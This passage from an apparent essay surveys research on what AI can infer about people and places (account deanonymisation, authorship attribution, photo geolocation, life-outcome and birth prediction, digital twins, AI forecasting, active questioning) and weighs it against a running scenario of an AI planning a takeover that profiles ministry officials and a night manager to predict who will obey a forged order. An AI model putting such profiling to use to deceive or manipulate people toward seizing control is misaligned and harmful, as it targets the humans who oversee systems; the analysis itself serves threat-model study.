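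Tastes and movements can identify people too. The paper that gave the 33-bit figure, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of films. Obscure films are the most useful because few customers have rated them. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records (recounted in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

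### Putting names to online accounts

The older methods needed data in neat tables. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary posts. To check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent web access and a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

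In a larger test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99% of answers had to be correct, it found 45.1% of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Choosing one account out of 89,000 takes only 16.4 bits of information, which a career history can easily supply. The adaptation did badly because it reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages, and lost most of the detail.

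When the number of accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people the system could identify with 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. The amount someone has written matters more than the number of accounts. In another test, researchers split each Reddit film fan's comments into two profiles and had the system match them. With 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

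The researchers also tried the agent on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them discussed their past research. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33. It named two others wrongly and refused or declined to answer for the other 22. Lermen and colleagues had no list of the true names, so they judged the matches by hand and caution that they can't fully verify them.

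They also warn that people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page probably care little about anonymity, so these users were easier to identify than most. They add that a skilled human investigator would have recognised the same clues, so the improvement is more in cost than in capability. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the strong claim, which is about inferences that people could not make at all.

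But a large enough fall in cost can make it possible to investigate many more people. If an investigator needed three hours per user, all 338 users would take about six months of full-time work. The agent cost between one and four dollars per user. An AI planning a takeover could afford to examine everyone who works for a ministry, while a human conspirator would have to choose a few.

In the tests so far, the person was always somewhere in the records. Suppose a system finds the right account for 50% of people who have one, picks a wrong account for 5% of them, and also names somebody for 5% of people who have no account. If everyone has an account, 0.50 / 0.55 = 91% of its answers are right. If only one person in ten has one, the figure is

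(0.1 × 0.50) / (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 50%.

The system can compensate by answering only when the match is very close. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of those matches with 90% of its answers correct. That would be very useful for finding some members of a large group, but much less useful for finding a particular one.

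### Recognising a writer from one text

More recent models can sometimes name an author from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. Their largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

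The model could do this because its training data included other writing by the same people. The researchers separately gave it only a person's name and asked how familiar it was with that person, and its answers predicted well whose reviews it would recognise. The results were similar for Reddit comments and short stories from after the model's training cutoff.

| Writers | Texts whose author Fable 5.2 named |
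|---|---|
| ICML reviewers it rated as very familiar | 76% |
| ICML reviewers it rated as unknown | 0% |
| Reddit users with over 500 posts in the same forum that year | 69% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit users with no earlier posts | 2% |
| Fiction authors with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads | 100% |
| Fiction authors with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

The same pattern appeared with texts written by AI systems. Fable 5.2 almost always recognised the company when it was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

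Smaller models do much worse. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), three openly available models had to pick a text's author from a list of names, without samples of the candidates' writing. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen. Random guessing would get 33% and 6.7%, so the names were almost no help to models with little information about how those people write.

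Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. *AuthBench* (2026) tested systems that, unlike Fable 5.2, had other texts by each author to compare with. The best system put a correct match in its top five for 18.7% of short documents and 54.3% of very long ones.

Models identify authors partly by knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right for 76% of the papers. Similarly, the topic of a machine-learning review narrows the candidates to people who work in machine learning,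 even before the model considers the reviewer's style.

One result supports the strong claim. When Fable 5.2 reasoned for longer about comments from Reddit users who were only slightly familiar to it, its accuracy rose from 8% to around 40%. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact figure is uncertain. Longer reasoning made no difference for very familiar users, and for unfamiliar users it raised accuracy only from zero to 8%. It therefore helped most when the model had a faint memory of the writer. A superintelligence might be able to use much fainter memories.

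Fable 5.2's confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. On the public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were correct. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence.

The night manager has probably published very little, so an AI would probably need her emails to recognise her as the writer of an anonymous complaint.

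### Inferring personal traits

Inferring someone's traits usually takes far fewer bits of information than finding their name. Even picking out their country from about 200 takes fewer than eight bits. *SPARC* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, who used 520 real Reddit profiles to show that language models can infer personal details about writers from text the models have not memorised. Lermen and colleagues cite a later system, AutoProfiler, that extracted such details with a reported accuracy of 85–92%.

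Accuracy figures for personal traits are easy to misread. If 70% of a forum's users are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time, and a system with 85% accuracy makes only half as many errors. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple statistical models could often do better than a naive guess of this kind at identifying gender, country of origin and personality type from Reddit comments, but their performance varied with the trait and the topic of the comments.

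Human annotators supplied the correct answers for Staab's 520 profiles, so the test mostly measures whether a model can find what a careful reader could, such as a home city revealed by a complaint about a particular tram line. It provides less evidence about traits that leave no clue in the text.

### Where was this photograph taken?

Photographs are the most striking example because the clues can be so slight. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see pictures from Google Street View and mark on a map where they think each was taken. Out of Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land, placing a picture within 200 kilometres of the right spot takes about ten bits of information, within 25 kilometres about 16, and within 25 metres about 36. A photograph contains far more than 36 bits, but using them to find the location requires knowing what different places look like.

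*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) presents a system trained on Street View pictures to guess where a picture was taken. The system divides the world into small regions, estimates which one the scene most resembles, and refines its guess by comparing the scene with known locations. It guessed within 25 kilometres of the correct location 40.4% of the time, ranked in the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, and won all six of its games against one of the world's best professionals.

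General-purpose models then began to do well without special training. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 named the right country for 84.5% of pictures but the right city for only 14.2%. Its average error was 681 kilometres, mainly because a few guesses were far off. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, over five rounds. Patterson was closer in three, but o3 scored more points because its best guesses were very close. According to *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson also put false coordinates for Bangkok in a picture's metadata, and o3 rejected them because the scene was clearly in the Andes.

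In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander connects this skill to the dispute about superintelligence. He introduces his test of o3 with the idea that a much greater intelligence could do things that seem impossible to us, as arrows and helicopters would to a chimpanzee in a tree. His readers' tests were less consistent. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader reports that o3 got one of five photos exactly right and put another on the wrong continent. It also found the exact location of a French town square, but spent over five minutes on a partly hidden shop name that a person would have read at once.

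The most informative recent test is by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*. It includes 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals, scored by a formula that approximates the game's own:

points = 5,000 × e^(−10d / 14,917),

where d is the distance from the right spot in kilometres. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 kilometres away. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, which corresponds to 70 kilometres. The conditions were different, however. The players had a map and one minute, while the models had no map and could take up to 40 steps. Taking the better of two players also favours the humans, and the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

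Opus 4.8 did at least as well when it could turn the camera but not move along the street. It averaged 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of 110 kilometres, and typically looked at less than a third of the scene around it. Believers in powerful inference would predict this result, since the model needed only a small part of the available evidence.

The models did much worse on questions about details. The five that were best at naming places got the country right in 82–89% of cases but the street in only 27–45%. In another task, the models had to find information that was out of view at the start, such as a shop's name or the number of objects along a road. No model got more than 35% of these right. Mao and colleagues found only a weak connection between this ability and skill at locating pictures.

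Ordinary photos can be harder to locate than Street View scenes. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 placed 37.8% of the photos in one collection within 25 kilometres of their true locations, but 18% in another.

A model may also give a precise answer when the picture contains no useful clue. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a picture and a hint from the user about its location that was up to six kilometres off. When the hint was three to six kilometres off, the models' typical error was about a quarter of the hint's at 44 sites with legible clues, and about 90% of the hint's at 65 sites without them. At the sites without clues, the models were typically just as far off as the hint when it was closer, so they were mostly repeating what the user had told them. An AI that included its own guess when asking such a model where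 a photo of a control room was taken might get that guess back as a confident answer.

### Finding a record and learning something new

All these successes combine a small clue with an enormous amount of background data. Sweeney had voter lists, Fable 5.2 had been trained on much of what the writers it identified had published, and PIGEON had been trained on street images from around the world. The possible answers were already in that data, so the clue only had to pick one out. A few dozen bits are enough to pick out a record, even one that contains millions of bits.

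These systems can do more than look things up, because the connection they make between a clue and a record may be new. For example, no public record showed who wrote the ICML reviews. A system can also sometimes identify a place that wasn't in its training photos. Haas and colleagues trained a second model on photos from Flickr and Wikipedia, then tested it on pictures mostly from places missing from those photos. Its median error was less than a fifth that of earlier systems. It must have relied largely on general patterns, such as how vegetation and buildings vary around the world.

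These inferences work because the unknown fact strongly affects the clue. A place determines much of how its photographs look, and writers' habits and interests affect everything they write. A decision that someone has not yet made has no such effect on their old emails.

The AI could still learn a good deal about her control room from matching. Suppose someone has complained on an anonymous forum about a reprimand for obeying a strange order. If her colleague has written enough elsewhere, the AI might work out that the complaint is his. It would then know how angry he is, and could reasonably think it more likely that he has been warning others. But the AI can use his name to find only what he has written or what others have recorded about him. If none of it mentions the car park, the AI still doesn't know whether he spoke to the night manager there.

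High scores on these tests are also weak evidence that a system can infer facts nobody has recorded, because researchers can score an answer only if they know the right one. Lermen and colleagues had to use people who had revealed their identities, and Mao and colleagues used streets that Google had photographed. To test whether a system can infer an unrecorded fact, researchers have to collect its prediction before they find out the answer.

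## How accurately can local and individual facts be predicted from outside?

Researchers can test inference fairly by withholding a fact from a predictor, or by asking for a forecast before the event, and then counting how often the predictions were right. A prediction can be wrong because the method is too weak to use the data, because the data lack something that somebody could have collected, or because the outcome depends on chance. A superintelligence would have much better methods than today's and might collect more data, but it could not remove chance. Estimating how accurate it could be therefore requires knowing the causes of today's errors as well as their size.

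### Counties and villages

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested language models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About 6,100 questions came from official statistics, such as median household income. A language model wrote the rest from local newspaper articles and local Reddit forums.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best on the questions with non-numerical answers, getting 56.8% right. The best score on numerical questions was 15.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with web search, but a numerical answer counted as correct only if it was within 2% of the true figure. An estimate of $60,000 for a county's median income of $62,000 would get no credit, although it would be close enough for most purposes.

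Web search had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions from 6.2% to 15.5% but lowered its score on the others from 47.0% to 35.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 points on the non-numerical questions and nothing on the numerical ones. (The paper reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, which matches the gap between Pro with search and the smaller Flash model without it.)

Every answer was on record somewhere, so chance can't explain these errors. Gao and colleagues suspect that the architecture of today's models is unsuited to local knowledge. A simpler explanation is that many of the facts appeared rarely or never in the training data, and the search tools failed to find them in county newsletters and municipal reports. That would also explain why a large Qwen3 model did no better than one an eighth of its size. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer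 ones with better search might do much better.

However, the test mostly measures stored knowledge, so it provides little evidence about inference. An AI that had never read a county's income could still estimate it from similar counties, as pollsters do with constituencies, but a reasonable estimate would usually fail the 2% rule.

Satellite estimates of village wealth are a better test. In 2020, Christopher Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on images of about 20,000 African villages where surveys had recorded what households owned. In countries left out of the training, the network explained about 70% of the variation in wealth between villages. Part of the remaining 30% is probably survey error, because surveys visit only some of a village's households. The satellite estimates were about as accurate as existing data from the ground.

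Wealth suits this method because it affects a village's roofs, roads and fields, which are visible from above. Changes in wealth were harder to detect, and the network explained at most half of the variation in how districts' wealth changed. Satellite images would help even less with social facts, such as which two families in a village have stopped speaking to each other.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

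Predictions about individual people have been much less accurate. Researchers followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers, and surveyed their families at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge gave competitors nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each child up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen. These included the child's school grades, a measure of perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that 160 teams competed.

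The organisers measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of always guessing the average),

so a perfect set of predictions scores 1 and guessing the average for everybody scores 0. The best model of school grades scored 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, its typical error was only 10% smaller than if it had ignored everything about the child. The best entries also did only slightly better than a formula with four variables that an expert had chosen.

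*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. The researchers predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The elaborate models typically raised R² by just 0.01 over a formula with a single variable.

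A few outcomes were much easier to predict. Household income had an R² of 0.53 and the child's height at fifteen had 0.62, but the child's sex and height at nine were nearly enough to predict the latter. Scales that combine several answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because random quirks in the separate answers partly cancel out.

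These figures are provisional because they come from half of the families, and the researchers plan to repeat the analysis on the rest. They used standard methods on about 2,000 cases and do not know whether TabPFN, the network trained on millions of synthetic tables, would do better. Weak methods could therefore be part of the problem, but hundreds of competitors and millions of models have improved very little on a simple formula.

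### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to investigate why life outcomes are hard to predict. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the Challenge's most accurate algorithm predicted. To avoid biasing the interviews, they did not tell the main interviewers the predicted or actual grades.

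They divide the average squared error of a set of predictions into two parts:

total error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose four children have identical records but grade averages of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The best forecast for all of them is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 0.5. This is the irreducible error, because no method can distinguish the four children. If an algorithm predicts 2.5 instead, the average squared error is 0.75. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better method or more training data could remove.

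One of the boys, whom the researchers call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. During the term his reported grades covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out and stopped it. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, after the survey at age nine. She began getting into fights and eventually dropped out of school.

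Neither event was in the data because neither had happened yet. Other important facts already existed when the researchers surveyed the families, but the survey left them out or recorded them too coarsely. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

The interviews make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible, but they don't measure how much. Once families know an outcome, they can usually find a reason for it, and 40 families are too few to show how often such reasons were the real cause.

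*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that no error should be treated as permanently irreducible, because whether an error can be reduced depends on what information is available. It concludes that nobody can know how close today's predictions are to the final limit. Charles's bad term was unpredictable from a survey taken when he was nine, but someone with access to his computer a week into the term might have predicted it easily.

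Both sides can be right. Lundberg and colleagues describe a limit on how much can be predicted from a given set of records, the same kind of limit as the 316 errors among the thousand officials. Their critics point out that the set can grow. An AI planning a takeover would also usually need to predict only days or weeks ahead instead of six years, which leaves less time for a death in the family or a move to the basement. But it would still miss events like the car-park conversation if they happened after its last update or left no trace.

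### Who will have a baby?

A Dutch competition gives the best estimate so far of how much error comes from each cause. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset was a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other came from official registers of the whole population, including about six million people in that age group, and had up to 25 years of information on their incomes, jobs, homes and relatives.

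The competition scored predictions by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one, and R is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. The best model using the registers found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it picked out actually had one. Its F1 was therefore 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / 1.19, or 0.59.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey | Registers |
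|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated plans for having children | 0.64 | not available |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Weak methods do not seem to be the main problem. On the register data, an older method based on decision trees scored 0.59, while a language model and a network designed for sequences of life events both scored 0.57. Combining the best models did not help, and adding data beyond about 100,000 people helped very little. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. All these methods may share a weakness that a superintelligence would not have, but the results give no sign of an easy improvement.

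Missing data mattered more. People's plans for having children, which the registers lack, gave a score of 0.64 on their own. When Sivak and colleagues removed these plans from two of the top survey models, the scores dropped substantially, even with the other survey answers. The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey model was still more accurate, although it had learned from only about a thousand people.

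To estimate the effect of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's plans are known and never change. The only remaining uncertainties are how long couples take to conceive, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. Even then, the best possible F1 in the survey sample is between 0.86 and 0.94, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception.

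A forecaster with detailed biological measurements might raise this ceiling by predicting some of what the simulation treats as chance. But the real limit might be lower, because the simulation ignores chance in meeting a partner, losing a job or changing one's mind. The best survey model scores at least 0.10 below the ceiling, and the gap must come from some mixture of weak methods, missing data and those other kinds of chance.

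For the night manager, the closest equivalent to a stated plan would be a record of what she says she would do if she received a suspicious order. Her ministry probably has no such record. Even if it did, her answer might predict less than people's plans for children do, because people often make those plans years in advance and she may never have thought about an order like this one.

### Language-model copies of people

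A language model can imitate a particular person instead of predicting outcomes from a table. Researchers create this imitation, called a digital twin, by giving the model a lot of personal information and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, relative to how consistently the people repeated their own answers. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers and their twins matched 68%, the relative accuracy would be 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%. This sensibly allows for people's inconsistency. However, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, note that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews covered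 the survey's questions.

Peng and colleagues ran a larger test with new questions, using twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and finances. They then gave 1,784 of these people and their twins new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The table compares the twins with models that had less information. Accuracy measures how close a predicted answer is to the person's own, so an answer that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

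| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and political party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly above the 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlations are more informative because they measure whether a twin gives a high answer when the person it models answers higher than other people do. The 500 answers clearly improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the differences between people.

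Suppose half of a group of officials will obey an order, and an AI predicts that half of them will. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.20 with the officials' decisions, it would predict 60% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but according to Peng and colleagues it was calculated across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure without capturing anything specific to the person. If people are asked whether they enjoy holidays and whether they enjoy visits to the dentist, a model that predicts "yes" and then "no" for everybody will match most people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested had low average errors because their answers stayed close to those of people in general. GPT-4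 was the most convincing exception.

Better training can reduce the shortfall. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on more than a million answers and choices by real people. Its average accuracy in predicting answers withheld from it was 0.504. Three recent general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 0.393 and 0.418 on the same test, so weak methods evidently explain some of the earlier failures.

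Chiron's developers report that its skill carried over to new people and to four questionnaires they had left out of its prediction training. But those questionnaires covered topics such as personality and career interests, and the training had included other personality questionnaires. An official's reaction to a forged order is much less like anything Chiron had practised on, since hardly anyone has data on such reactions. Nobody else appears to have repeated the developers' results yet.

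Chiron did better at predicting how groups of people respond. Ye and colleagues tested it on 15 social science experiments that they had kept out of its training, such as a comparison of two ways to word a negotiation. It correctly predicted which group would give higher answers about 90% of the time. Its average error in the size of the difference was 0.22 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The general-purpose models greatly exaggerated the effects and were off by at least 1.25 standard deviations.

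An AI with a tool like this could choose the message wording that works best on officials in general, but it would learn much less about how the night manager would react.

### Can AI forecast better than people?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in such forecasts comes from the randomness of the events, and that people already forecast nearly as well as this randomness allows, which would leave a superintelligence little room to improve.

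In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters but projected that they could be by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

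The cup is not conclusive evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because its human entrants may not be the world's best, its questions reach only about four months ahead, and parity is less than a meaningful lead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But he also admits that a year earlier he thought AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The results have moved quickly in the direction Narayanan and Kapoor doubted.

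Earlier evidence already gave some reason to doubt that ordinary human skill marks a fixed limit on prediction. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that the best human forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If people with access to the same news can differ that much, chance can't have been what limited the ordinary forecasters. A forecaster better than any human might predict even further ahead, but no one knows how far.

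Winning a tournament also shows only that an AI made smaller errors than its rivals. It doesn't show whether those errors were small or how much of the error was due to chance. An AI and a person could both be far from the limit of how accurately the questions can be predicted, or both be close to it, with luck on a few questions explaining the difference in their scores.

The AI systems gain much of their advantage from reading. For one question, an agent from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future estimates that a week of its author's research would take an AI half an hour. Believers in the strong claim would expect this, because the information was available and people had not had time to use it.

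But the cup's questions concern public events, such as the price of oil or whether a virus outbreak on a ship would spread to people who had not been on board. Thousands of people write about such things, and entrants could revise their forecasts as new reports arrived. An AI predicting the night manager's decision would have no news reports about her week, and it could not revise its forecast after sending the order. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that AI can extract more from plentiful records, but very weak evidence about facts with few records or none.

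A planner also has to forecast the effects of its own actions, such as phoning the manager before it sends the order, and past records may not show what those effects will be, as happened with the strict managers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expect gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best people at such questions.

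The article also says that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. This may be because they usually start from how often similar things happened before, which works badly for new kinds of events. An AI takeover would also be new, as would many of the situations it created for the people involved.

Testing forecasts of cause and effect is difficult, because nobody can rerun an election with one thing changed. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to get around this. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and compare the difference it makes with the AI's forecast. This should show how well an AI can reason about the effects of an action when it has good information. But an AI's files on a control room would be incomplete, whereas a saved game contains the complete state of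 its world.

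## Can a few chosen questions or tests fill the gap?

Most of the predictors in these tests could not ask for the one fact they lacked. The blog post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* has an example of why that matters. If a man says that the first of his three siblings is male and the second female, no superintelligence can tell from this whether the third is male or female. It might find out from family photos on his Facebook page, as the post notes, but asking him would be simpler.

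### Repeated halving

Suppose an office requires a second signature on every purchase above a cut-off somewhere between £0 and £1,000, and an outsider tries to find the cut-off to within £1 by reading purchase records at random. The cut-off must lie between the largest purchase with one signature and the smallest with two. After about 1,000 records, that gap is typically £2 wide, so a guess in the middle is within £1. By then, only one new record in 500 falls inside the gap and narrows it further.

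An outsider who can ask questions would first ask, "Does a £500 purchase need a second signature?" The answer rules out half the range, and a question about the middle of what remains halves it again. Ten questions narrow a £1,000 range to just under £1. *Activized Learning* (2011) proves that for cut-offs like this one, log₂(m) + 1 chosen examples work as well as m random ones. Finding a cut-off to within one part in a million takes about a million random examples but only 20 chosen ones.

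Halving works only if the outsider can wait for each answer before asking the next question. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) counts rounds, meaning how many times the learner sends a batch of questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to narrow the cut-off to a range of £1.

| Rounds | Questions per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
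| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Even one chance to follow up saves more than 900 questions.

If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it provides at most 0.53 bits, so the outsider needs about 19 questions instead of 10. Halving does much worse if the clerks are inconsistent about borderline purchases, because most of its questions are about those. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) cites a classical result that when answers are noisy enough, choosing examples has no advantage over taking them at random. Zhu lets the learner decline to classify uncertain cases, with a slightly smaller penalty than for guessing, and this again greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Similarly, someone who can avoid borderline purchases doesn't need to know exactly where the cut-off is.

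The kind of question also matters. Suppose that only purchases between £412 and £415 need a second signature, because of an old fraud. A "no" for £500 doesn't show whether the range lies above or below it, so the outsider might have to ask about hundreds of amounts. But if the outsider can ask a clerk for one purchase that did need two signatures, about 20 questions are enough to find both ends of the range by repeatedly halving the interval that contains each end. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that such requests for a counterexample can be exponentially more powerful than asking about one case at a time. A well-informed person can therefore be far more useful than a database that only answers queries about particular entries.

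Language models have needed some help to choose good questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested them on 20 Questions, in which a player has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify what another player is thinking of. Its method calculates how many bits of information each possible question would provide on average, then asks the one with the highest average. If 16 animals are equally likely, a question that splits them eight and eight provides one bit, while "Is it a penguin?" provides an average of only 0.34. Choosing questions this way substantially improved the models' success rate.

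Later work builds on this idea. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has a model propose up to 15 questions that would split its remaining candidates roughly in half. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to ask better questions itself, while a second model supplies the answers. A real inquiry is usually harder than this game, because in the game somebody always knows the answer.

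### A thousand separate facts

Chosen questions are ideal for finding a cut-off because each answer also settles many other cases. If £500 needs a second signature, so does every larger amount. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) relates the benefit of choosing examples to the star number, which is roughly the largest number of cases where any one could change its answer while the others kept theirs. For the cut-off it is two, because only the purchases just above and just below can change sides alone. When answers contain no errors, choosing examples clearly helps if the star number is much smaller than the number of random examples a learner would need.

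For a thousand independent facts, such as the decisions of the thousand officials, the star number is 1,000. If each decision is equally likely to go either way, there are 1,000 bits to learn, and each yes-or-no answer provides at most one. Learning all the decisions therefore takes at least 1,000 answers on average, even if some questions cover many officials at once.

This limit applies to yes-or-no answers, but an answer in ordinary prose can contain much more information. If somebody had compiled a list of all the decisions, a copy of it would be enough.

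Good prior knowledge also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose a planner has made 100 independent guesses and is 95% sure of each. The remaining uncertainty is 100 × h(0.05), or about 29 bits, where h is the binary entropy function, so finding every mistake takes at least 29 yes-or-no questions on average. A simple method takes about 43. The planner sorts its guesses into 20 groups of five, asks whether everything in each group is correct, and checks the guesses one by one in any group with a mistake. On average, about 4.5 groups will contain one, which gives 20 + 4.5 × 5 questions. This method requires someone who knows about all five facts in a group and answers truthfully.

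### What a fact is worth

Planners don't need to know everything about a situation. The value of information is how much better a planner can expect to do by learning the answer to a question before choosing. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice.

Suppose a driver can take a mountain road or a valley road. The mountain road takes one hour if it is open, but five if it is closed and the driver has to turn back. It has an 80% chance of being open. The valley road always takes three hours. Without more information, the driver should choose the mountain road, which takes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 hours. If the driver first phones to find out whether the mountain road is open, the average falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 hours. The information saves an average of 24 minutes, so a five-minute call is worthwhile.

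If the valley road took only 45 minutes, the driver would choose it whatever the answer, so the answer would be worth nothing. It provides 0.72 bits in both cases, so the number of bits doesn't measure a fact's value. An AI with a thousand gaps in its knowledge of a town might need to fill only three.

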